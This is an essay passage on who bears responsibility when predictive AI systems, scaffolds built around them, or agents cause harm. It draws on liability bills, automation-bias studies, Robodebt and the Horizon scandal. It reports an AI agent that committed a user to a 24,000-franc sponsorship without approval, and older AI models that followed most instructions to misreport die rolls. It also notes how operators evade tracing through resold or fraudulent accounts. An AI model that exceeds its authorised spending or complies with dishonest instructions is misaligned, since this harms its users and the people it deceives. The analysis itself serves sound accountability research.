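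Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act may be the only proposal here whose scope would favour predictors. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft concerns harm that developers' agents cause, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If the final text covers only agents, a company could avoid this strict liability by building a predictor instead. That would give companies a financial reason to build predictors, but it would also make it harder for victims of a predictor's errors to win their cases.

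The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI tools over autonomous agents, yet its model bills place much of the burden on developers. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would have courts consider whether a person could understand, direct and override the model. A predictor should do well on this test, since it doesn't act on its answers. But courts would also consider whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards against misuse, and the developer would have to keep test results and logs of the model's behaviour for six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could infer that they were unfavourable to the developer, so deleting the guardrail's estimates could weaken the developer's defence.

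The second model bill covers disasters, for which Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets a threshold of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would exempt operators from this liability, though other laws would still apply to them. A developer that releases a model's parameters would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Under the full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026), victims need not prove an "absence of human control", so a developer could be liable for a massacre that a human operator planned and carried out with a predictor's help.

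Such a bill would also settle a dispute about existing law. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably qualify, but notes that the rule excludes activities in common usage. That exception might soon apply to a predictor open to the public. Desai's main example is software that escapes from an isolated test environment, which is much closer to a rogue agent than to a predictor whose correct answer somebody misuses.

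DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the EU's new rules, which are already law, count developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Pinsent Masons explains that the old directive still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026, so a predictor already on sale may stay under the old rules.

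However, the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A predictor is software, but its answer is information. Courts will have to decide whether the software or the information is at fault when a predictor wrongly gives a 0.01 chance that a weedkiller will kill a neighbour's fish.

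If they decide the software was defective, the homeowner's decision to spray would not reduce what the developer owes the neighbour. The directive does not let a manufacturer pay less because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage.

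## Who is responsible when the operator automates the use of a predictor?

A predictor answers a question, and the operator decides what to do next. The operator can automate that decision with a program that reads the answers and acts on them. The predictor's lack of goals then no longer guarantees that a human chose each act.

Bengio and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by building a system that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answer.

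### How a predictor becomes part of an agent

Suppose a lawn-care company has promised to clear a customer's lawn by Saturday. Its programmer writes a scaffold that does the following:

1. It lists some possible actions, such as spraying product A, B or C.
2. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the lawn is to be clear by Saturday if the company takes that action.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
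4. It adds the result to the context of the next query and starts again.

In symbols, the scaffold picks the action a that maximises Q(goal | context, a). If the predictor returns 0.70 for product A, 0.85 for B and 0.95 for C, the scaffold orders C. No query included the fish next door, so they may die if C is also the most poisonous to fish, even though every answer was correct.

The predictor still has no goal. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Here the predictor supplies the intelligence, and the scaffold supplies the ability to act and the goals, along with a memory. The system needs this memory to follow a plan because the predictor treats every query as new. Bengio and colleagues say that one could convert their system into an agent by feeding outputs and new observations back into the next query, and that they want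 to avoid this when the system is supposed to be non-agentic.

The source of the list of actions matters. A programmer who typed in three products could have checked what each one does to fish. A more ambitious scaffold would query the predictor for what a skilled professional would do next and accept the highest-scoring answer. The company might then carry out an action that no human had considered.

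### Three arrangements

The operator's part in a harm depends on how much of this process runs without a person.

| Arrangement | Who set the goal? | Who chose the step? | What could people foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, then a human act | The operator | The operator | The operator could foresee any effect they asked about, and any that a sensible person would expect. |
| A loop in which a human approves each step | The operator, through the scaffold | The scaffold proposed it and an employee accepted it. | The employee could foresee whatever they had time to find out about the step. |
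| An unattended loop | The operator, through the scaffold | The scaffold, using the predictor's answers | The operator could foresee that some steps would go wrong, but perhaps not this one. |

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests that courts ask similar questions when an AI agent causes harm. Yao asks who controlled the goal and who controlled the means at each stage of an incident, since control can shift from one stage to the next.

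*Mata v. Avianca*, one of Yao's cases, resembles the first arrangement. Lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. They chose to file it and could have looked up the decisions. The court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers.

Another case is closer to the unattended loop. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or something the agent chose without showing him.

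A scaffold around a predictor could easily have done the same, since buying a sponsorship may well be the surest way to get a speaking slot. Its operator would be in much the same position as Heyneman, who set the goal and accepted some risk but did not choose the step that cost him money.

Approval would have worked well in Davos, where Heyneman would have needed a few seconds to reject a single bill for 24,000 francs. Approval works less well when there are many steps and the dangerous ones look ordinary.

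### Approving 600 steps a day

If the lawn-care company's scaffold sends one employee 600 proposals in an eight-hour shift, the employee has an average of 48 seconds for each proposal, assuming no breaks.

Suppose also that a proper check takes five minutes, because the employee has to look for ponds on a map, read the product label and check the wind. The employee could then check 96 of the 600 proposals, or 16%. Checking all of them would take 50 hours, so the company would need seven employees.

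Even careful employees would miss some problems. If 2% of the proposals are harmful and the employees catch 90% of those, then 12 harmful proposals arrive each day and on average 1.2 get through. Over 250 working days, the company would carry out about 300 harmful steps, each with a named person's approval.

Those approvals would look like human choices in the company's log, but the speed recorded there would be evidence that the employee could not have known much about each lawn. The speed would be better evidence against the manager who set the workload, because the manager knew the number of proposals and the length of the shift. A court could find the manager's decision negligent even if it excused the employee, although in practice staff sometimes take the blame for a system's errors.

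One way to reduce the load is to show people only the unusual cases. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) advise small companies to start with agents that need human approval and to let a system handle standard cases alone only once its results are stable. If the scaffold referred 5% of its 600 proposals for review, the employee would have 30 to check and 16 minutes for each. But the other 570 would run in an unattended loop, and their safety would depend on how well the scaffold identifies unusual cases. For example, a scaffold that doesn't check for ponds would treat a lawn beside one as a standard case.

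### How readily people accept bad advice

More time would not entirely solve the problem because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Estimates of its strength vary widely across experiments.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the largest effects, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures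 directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

Training does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

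That average includes the three cases in which the advice was sound, so the effect in the other three was probably larger. The doctors also had more than twelve minutes for each case, about fifteen times as long as the lawn-care employee had.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one after good advice in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger. The 7% understates how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

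*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. An overseer who behaved this way would block some useful steps but would not automatically approve every step.

Differences in participants and tasks may explain much of this variation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer.

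The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The reasoning given by LawZero's Explainer could likewise make a mistaken estimate more persuasive to a hurried employee.

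An expert who approves a few familiar decisions may therefore be an effective check on a scaffold. The lawn-care employee is less likely to be one, because clicking "approve" takes a second, while finding a reason to refuse takes five minutes.

### What the EU asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the Act calls automation bias), interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires operators to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

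These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes affect operators as well as developers. The EU also postponed the duty to keep logs.

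The Act does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. It is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company that used a predictor to screen job applicants could train its overseers, give them a stop button and still send each of them 600 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each application. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace, but would have to base the argument on the Act's general wording.

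Lawn care is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the operator's duties do not apply to people who use AI for private purposes. The company and the homeowner would therefore both be free to run an unattended loop.

### Spelling out the act or setting a loose goal

Automation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Each of 597 participants watched ten rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents, so they could make money by lying.

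Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine do it, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose a dataset in which the reports were honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
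| A machine with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the moral discomfort of lying. Turning a dial towards profit is more comfortable than writing the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6", because it gets the same money without requiring the person to spell out the lie.

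The gap between 75% and 15% probably overstates the difference. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial slightly towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The stakes were tiny, and people might not behave the same way if they risked a lawsuit.

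The comparison between rules and goals is the most useful part of the experiment for understanding operator responsibility. It suggests that people behave better when they have to specify the act. Their intent is also easier to prove, because a rule to report 6 for every 2 is nearly a confession, while a participant who chose "maximize profit" can say that they never meant the machine to misreport. A homeowner who must decide to spray product C beside a pond is like the participants who reported the rolls themselves, while a company that tells a scaffold to clear as many lawns as possible is more like those who chose a goal on the dial.

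Specifying the act did not fully prevent dishonesty. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote rules for a machine instead of reporting the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. They did not test step-by-step approval, so it remains unclear how honest people are when a machine proposes the lie and they only have to click to approve it.

People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, which complicates the comparison. In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, and about 25% asked for cheating. This is close to the figure for explicit rules, and participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked human assistants. An operator who has to write a sentence to an AI agent may therefore feel more restraint than one who sets a number in a scaffold.

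Across the die-roll task and a similar one about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, human assistants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, all now old, obeyed about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about honesty did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each instruction, worked best.

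An ordinary scaffold cannot object on moral grounds either, because it is code that does what its author wrote. A company that replaces its human sprayers with an unattended loop also loses the employee who might have seen the pond and refused to spray.

### Goals written in code

LawZero answers that an investigator can at least read a scaffold's goals. Bengio and colleagues also require every choice the scaffold makes outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria.

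Code can also set firm limits. A scaffold that checks every payment against a cap of 500 francs would have blocked the Davos sponsorship, whereas an AI agent might misread or ignore the same limit in its instructions. If the operator left out the cap, that would be good evidence of carelessness, because a line of code takes almost no effort to write.

But a goal can be easy to read and still be loosely specified. "Clear as many lawns as possible" is as plain as "maximize profit" on the dial. Nobody chose to spray product C beside the pond, so an audit would show only that the company wanted clear lawns and had not mentioned fish.

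LawZero's guardrail might catch that step, since it can ask about harms that the operator forgot. However, it assesses each release separately, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. Suppose each of the 600 daily steps has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious harm in a day is then:

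1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

They suggest giving the whole sequence a risk budget and dividing it among the steps, but leave the details to future work. They also note that an agent needs a cautious default action. Withholding an answer is usually safe when a person has asked a question, but a scaffold that stops halfway through a job may create a hazard, such as an open tank of weedkiller left on the lawn.

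The larger limitation is that these requirements apply only to scaffolds that follow LawZero's design. Another operator could write a scaffold with no guardrail or log, or have an AI write it, in which case the goal might be in code that no human had read. A developer that runs the predictor on its own servers may notice thousands of similar queries from one customer, but it would not see the queries of an operator who runs an open-weight model privately.

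Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot deal with such risks, and also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. An operator who deliberately leaves out a guardrail has made a human choice that a court could punish. But the court would first have to learn that the scaffold existed, and the only copy may be on the operator's computer.

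## Who is responsible when many people share in the use?

The operator of a predictor is often an organisation where one person writes the question, another reads the answer and a third acts on it. Suppose an analyst at the lawn-care company enters, "If we spray product C in dry weather, fish nearby will die," and gets a probability of 0.02. A manager tells the crew that C is safe for fish. The crew sprays it an hour before a storm, and rain washes it into a pond. The predictor's answer was correct, and humans made every choice, as the argument for predictors requires, but nobody who controlled the sprayer knew the danger.

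### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He named this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility.

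Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. He also notes that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Thompson would judge people by their own contributions and suggests describing the harm more narrowly. For example, perhaps nobody caused an oil spill, but somebody decided to skip the usual safety precautions. Ignorance is also a weak excuse when the mistake is a common kind that any competent official would expect. The lawn-care manager should have known that a condition such as "in dry weather" easily gets lost when people pass on a message.

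Braham and van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that people are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible for a joint outcome. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The poisoned pond looks like a case of fragmented responsibility, with the manager responsible for the misleading message and the crew perhaps for ignoring the forecast. But Thompson admits that an organisation can do more harm than the total its members are individually to blame for.

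### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, one of which was the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied these barriers to machine learning.

| Barrier | How it protects people from blame | How it could arise with a predictor |
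|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people and components contribute that it is hard to find who was at fault. | One company trains the predictor, another writes the scaffold, and the staff of a third use it. |
| Bugs | People accept errors as an unavoidable part of software. | The developer calls a harmful estimate an ordinary statistical error. |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible human. | A manager says that the predictor got it wrong. |
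| Ownership without liability | Companies own and sell software but refuse responsibility for it in their terms of service. | The terms state that operators rely on the answers at their own risk. |

Nissenbaum was writing about ordinary software, which has no goals. None of the barriers depends on a system having goals, so an AI without them does not automatically remove the barriers.

Machine learning makes it more plausible to blame failures on bugs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6%. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, they may still call this a bug when the cause was negligence. A predictor's developer could also excuse a bad prediction as an expected error, since even a perfect predictor will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens.

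A predictor should be harder to use as a scapegoat, however. Cooper and colleagues note that people who describe AI systems as intelligent make them sound like autonomous actors that could be at fault. It is harder to make a system that only returns a number sound this way. The protection is limited, because Air Canada tried to blame a chatbot that only answered questions.

Predictors may also involve fewer parties than agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed agents assembled from a model, plug-ins, memory and sub-agents that different parties supply or run. A supervisor may see only the final output, even though the crucial event happened several steps earlier in another party's component. A homeowner who queries a predictor directly avoids most of this problem, but a company that puts the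 predictor inside a large scaffold does not.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with a calculation far simpler than a predictor. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual income figures from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. It divided each person's income evenly over a period to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, and compared the result with what they had reported.

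Suppose somebody earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The person correctly reported no income while on benefits. The tax office recorded A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. This average made it look as if the person had hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain such a discrepancy to its satisfaction.

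The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The judgment quotes at length from the royal commission that investigated the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that included the department's advice that the law would have to change. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The warning had been lost, as "in dry weather" was at the lawn-care company, but this time the omission was partly deliberate. The royal commission found that Morrison knew the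 plan still involved averaging and "chose not to inquire" why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejects the commission's criticism.

The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The announcement said the other four had not acted corruptly. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Morrison was one of those four.

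Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted, although investigators made both of them account for their actions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

Some officials faced workplace discipline instead. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people's cases went to the Australian Public Service Commission, which found in 2024 that 12 of the people had breached the public service's code of conduct. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that officials and agency heads could face disciplinary findings after leaving their jobs.

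Establishing who should pay was much easier. The victims' lawyers alleged wrongdoing by five senior officials, and Justice Beach thought a trial would have centred on what each official had been thinking. But Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for what the officials did, since they were doing their jobs. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The money comes from taxpayers, including some of the scheme's victims.

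People chose Robodebt's method, wrote it down and received legal warnings about it. An AI agent given a vague goal could, in principle, have invented the scheme without anybody choosing it. The argument for predictors is that their use should leave evidence of human decisions, as Robodebt did. That evidence helped the victims and the investigators, but it has still not led to the conviction of anyone in charge.

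### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In Britain, by contrast, the authorities quickly identified individuals and punished many of them, but they were the wrong people. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices, and their contracts made them responsible for money missing from their branches. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When faulty software showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people.

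Attribution seemed easy, because the accounts identified the branch and the contract named the person responsible for it. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters could hardly produce any, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has since examined what happened, with 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses (Hodge Jones & Allen, *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*). The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the ordeal as "disastrous" and says that some people were held responsible for small sums while others went to prison. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post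 Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate, according to the conclusion quoted in Jones (2025), *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*.

In 2024 Parliament overturned most of the convictions by statute. By late 2025, Post Office and government compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

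The people in charge have faced much slower proceedings. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) notes that an inquiry has no power to find anybody civilly or criminally liable, though prosecutors can act alongside it. Verity (2026) reported in *Post Office*, a BBC Panorama programme, that the Metropolitan Police was looking at more than 50 "persons of interest", including managers, investigators and lawyers. In a Post Office (2025) statement, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades". Many people therefore contributed to this scandal too, but under the contract and in the accounts, only one person in each branch appeared responsible.

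### The moral crumple zone

The sub-postmasters were in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the people who built or bought it.

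An article on AIhub argues that people in this position also take on the work of correcting the system's errors, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. Many sub-postmasters covered false shortfalls with their own money, so their accounts balanced and the Post Office had one less reason to suspect the software.

Elish's idea usually applies to real accidents, such as a plane crash after an autopilot disengages. Horizon was worse in one respect, because in many branches no money was missing. The Post Office knew who ran these branches but was wrong to conclude that a crime had taken place.

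A predictor's query log could mislead in a similar way. It might show that a junior employee asked about product C and received an answer of 0.02, but not that a manager chose the wording, forbade further queries and set a deadline. Automation bias may also have made the employee less likely to question the answer. An investigator who relied only on the log would identify who operated the predictor, but that person might not be the one who should answer for the harm.

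Jenkins and colleagues offer a better test in their report, which holds that someone can oversee an AI effectively only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures for raising problems. The sub-postmasters could not inspect or correct Horizon, and reporting problems often achieved nothing. If an employee who queries a predictor is in the same position, the blame should move to whoever assigned the work.

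Thompson proposes that organisations name overseers in advance whose job is to monitor how the organisation works and correct its structural faults. If an overseer neglects this job, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the harm. The lawn-care company could appoint somebody to check how staff word their queries and how they pass on the answers.

The overseer must have enough independence and information to do the job, or the company will just create another moral crumple zone. Thompson acknowledges that the remedy also adds staff and cost. For government systems, the Robodebt commission recommended similar oversight from outside. It called for a body to audit automated decisions and for publication of the rules and algorithms behind them.

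### When every claim fails

Users of a predictor may also have no connection with one another. Suppose disease, heat and other causes kill the fish in 100 of a district's ponds in an average year. Every homeowner next to a pond then starts using a predictor to choose weedkillers, without asking about fish. The yearly number rises to 130, and nothing else has changed. By the time anybody tests the water, the weedkiller has broken down, so nobody can tell the 30 extra cases from the rest.

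The chance that the predictor's use caused any particular case is:

30 / 130 ≈ 23%

Each of the 130 pond owners sues the homeowner next door. Each owner can show that the neighbor was careless, but must also prove that the carelessness more likely than not killed the fish. The chance that it did is only 23%, so every claim fails and the homeowners pay nothing for the 30 harms they caused.

The result changes abruptly if the number of cases more than doubles:

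| Cases per year | Cases due to the predictor's use | Chance for any one case | Claims that succeed | Cases the homeowners pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 23% | None | 0 |
| 190 | 90 | 47% | None | 0 |
| 210 | 110 | 52% | All | 210 |

With 190 cases, the homeowners pay nothing for the 90 harms they caused, and with 210, they pay for 100 harms they did not cause. A better predictor would not solve this. If a pond owner asked it whether the spraying next door had killed the fish, and there was no other evidence, the correct answer would be a probability of 0.23.

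Even the figure of 23% depends on reliable statistics. If cases are independent and average 100 a year, the yearly number will typically vary by about 10 through chance. A rise to 110 could therefore be chance, but a rise to 130 would be hard to explain that way. The predictor might also prevent some fish deaths. If it prevented 20 and caused 50, the total would still be 130, but the chance that it caused any one death would be 50/130, or 38%.

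Harm can also come from many contributions that are harmless on their own. Suppose a river's fish die if more than 500 gardens spray on the same day, and 600 do. Each homeowner could ask a predictor how likely it is that not spraying would save the fish. The correct answer is close to zero for all of them, because the other 599 gardens would still be enough to kill the fish.

If a court asked only whether the fish would have lived without one homeowner's spraying, it would find that nobody caused their deaths. Under the definition Porter and colleagues suggest, all 600 homeowners are causes, because each is a necessary part of some group of 501 that would have been enough to kill the fish. Some courts make an exception along these lines, but the pond owners can't use it, because most of their neighbours contributed nothing to the deaths.

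### Market-share liability and levies

One remedy for the ponds is to make each homeowner pay in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. If the fish in each pond are worth $1,000, every homeowner pays about $231, and the total is $30,000, the value of the 30 harms. This gives homeowners as a group the right financial incentive to be careful. But the 30 owners whose fish died from spraying recover less than a quarter of their loss, and the other 100 receive money for fish that would have died anyway. The owners also need 130 separate lawsuits, each of which would cost far more than the $231 at stake.

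Suing the few companies that develop predictors would be cheaper. The best-known model for this is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't show which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would have to pay according to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.

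Sindell blamed DES but did not know which company had made it. The pond owners do not know whether a predictor was involved in their loss, so a court would have to combine the two calculations. If three developers' predictors answered 50%, 30% and 20% of the district's weedkiller queries, the developers would owe $15,000, $9,000 and $6,000 of the $30,000. The owners would also have to show that the developers had done something wrong, which would be difficult if the predictors answered every question correctly.

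Dividing liability by market share is fairest when the products are identical, as DES pills largely were. Predictors may differ greatly in accuracy and guardrails, so a careful developer with half the market would pay for the faults of a careless one. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and their makers marketed them in different ways. Also, nobody knows the market share of an open-weight predictor, because people can copy it and run it privately.

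A government could avoid lawsuits altogether by charging developers a small levy on each query and paying the money into a compensation fund. If people in the district made a million queries a year, three cents a query would cover the $30,000. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries in a similar way since the 1980s, through a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. People don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination.

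Running a fund also costs money. The Robodebt settlement offers A$1,750 without proof of loss to many of those who had repaid unlawful debts, which saves a great deal of work. Even so, the Federal Court of Australia allowed up to A$60 million for administering A$475 million in compensation, or about 13% of the compensation, although the government already had records of the debts. A fund to compensate owners for dead fish would have no such records, and owners whose fish had died of disease would have an incentive to apply.

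Proportional liability, market shares and levies could compensate people harmed by AI agents just as effectively as people harmed by predictors, so they give no reason to prefer predictors. They also weaken the link between a person's choice and what that person pays. Under a flat levy of three cents per question, for example, the developer pays even when a homeowner asks whether spraying would harm the fish and then decides not to spray.

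## Can an anonymous operator be found?

In most of the examples so far, the operator was easy to find. The homeowner lived next to the pond, and the neighbours knew which lawn-care company had sprayed. Suppose instead that somebody asks a predictor which weedkiller is most likely to kill trout, then poisons a trout farm at night, unseen. Under premise 4 of the argument for predictors, investigators can identify that person.

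### From the dead trout to a person

Investigators who start from the AI have to establish that somebody used a particular AI system to cause the harm, which account sent the query, and who was behind the account. That person must also be somewhere a court can reach. The difficulty depends mostly on how the poisoner got access to the predictor.

| How the operator got access | Linking the harm to an AI system | Linking the query to an account | Linking the account to a person within reach of the law |
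|---|---|---|---|
| Their own account on a hosted model, which the developer runs on its servers | The developer can search its logs, if it kept them and knows what to look for. | The logs normally show the account. | Payment and contact details help if they are genuine. |
| An open-weight model on their own computer | The only record may be on that computer. | There is no account. | Investigators must find the person in some other way. |
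| Access bought from a reseller | The developer may still have the query. | The account belongs to the reseller. | The reseller may not know its customers, or may be abroad. |
| A stolen account | The developer may still have the query. | The account belongs to the victim of the theft. | The account details lead to an innocent person. |

Even with a hosted model, the police would at first have no reason to look for a log, because a dead trout is not evidence that anyone consulted a predictor. They may well catch the poisoner through a shop receipt or a roadside camera and learn about the predictor only when they search the poisoner's phone. The log would then help prove what the poisoner knew, but it would not have helped the police find them.

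An account usually corresponds to one person, but not when access is resold. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Claude account that turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them drafted a whole grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour.

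Some people do not know which AI they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If one of those answers had led to harm, an investigator with the customer's chat history would have asked about Kimi instead of Claude.

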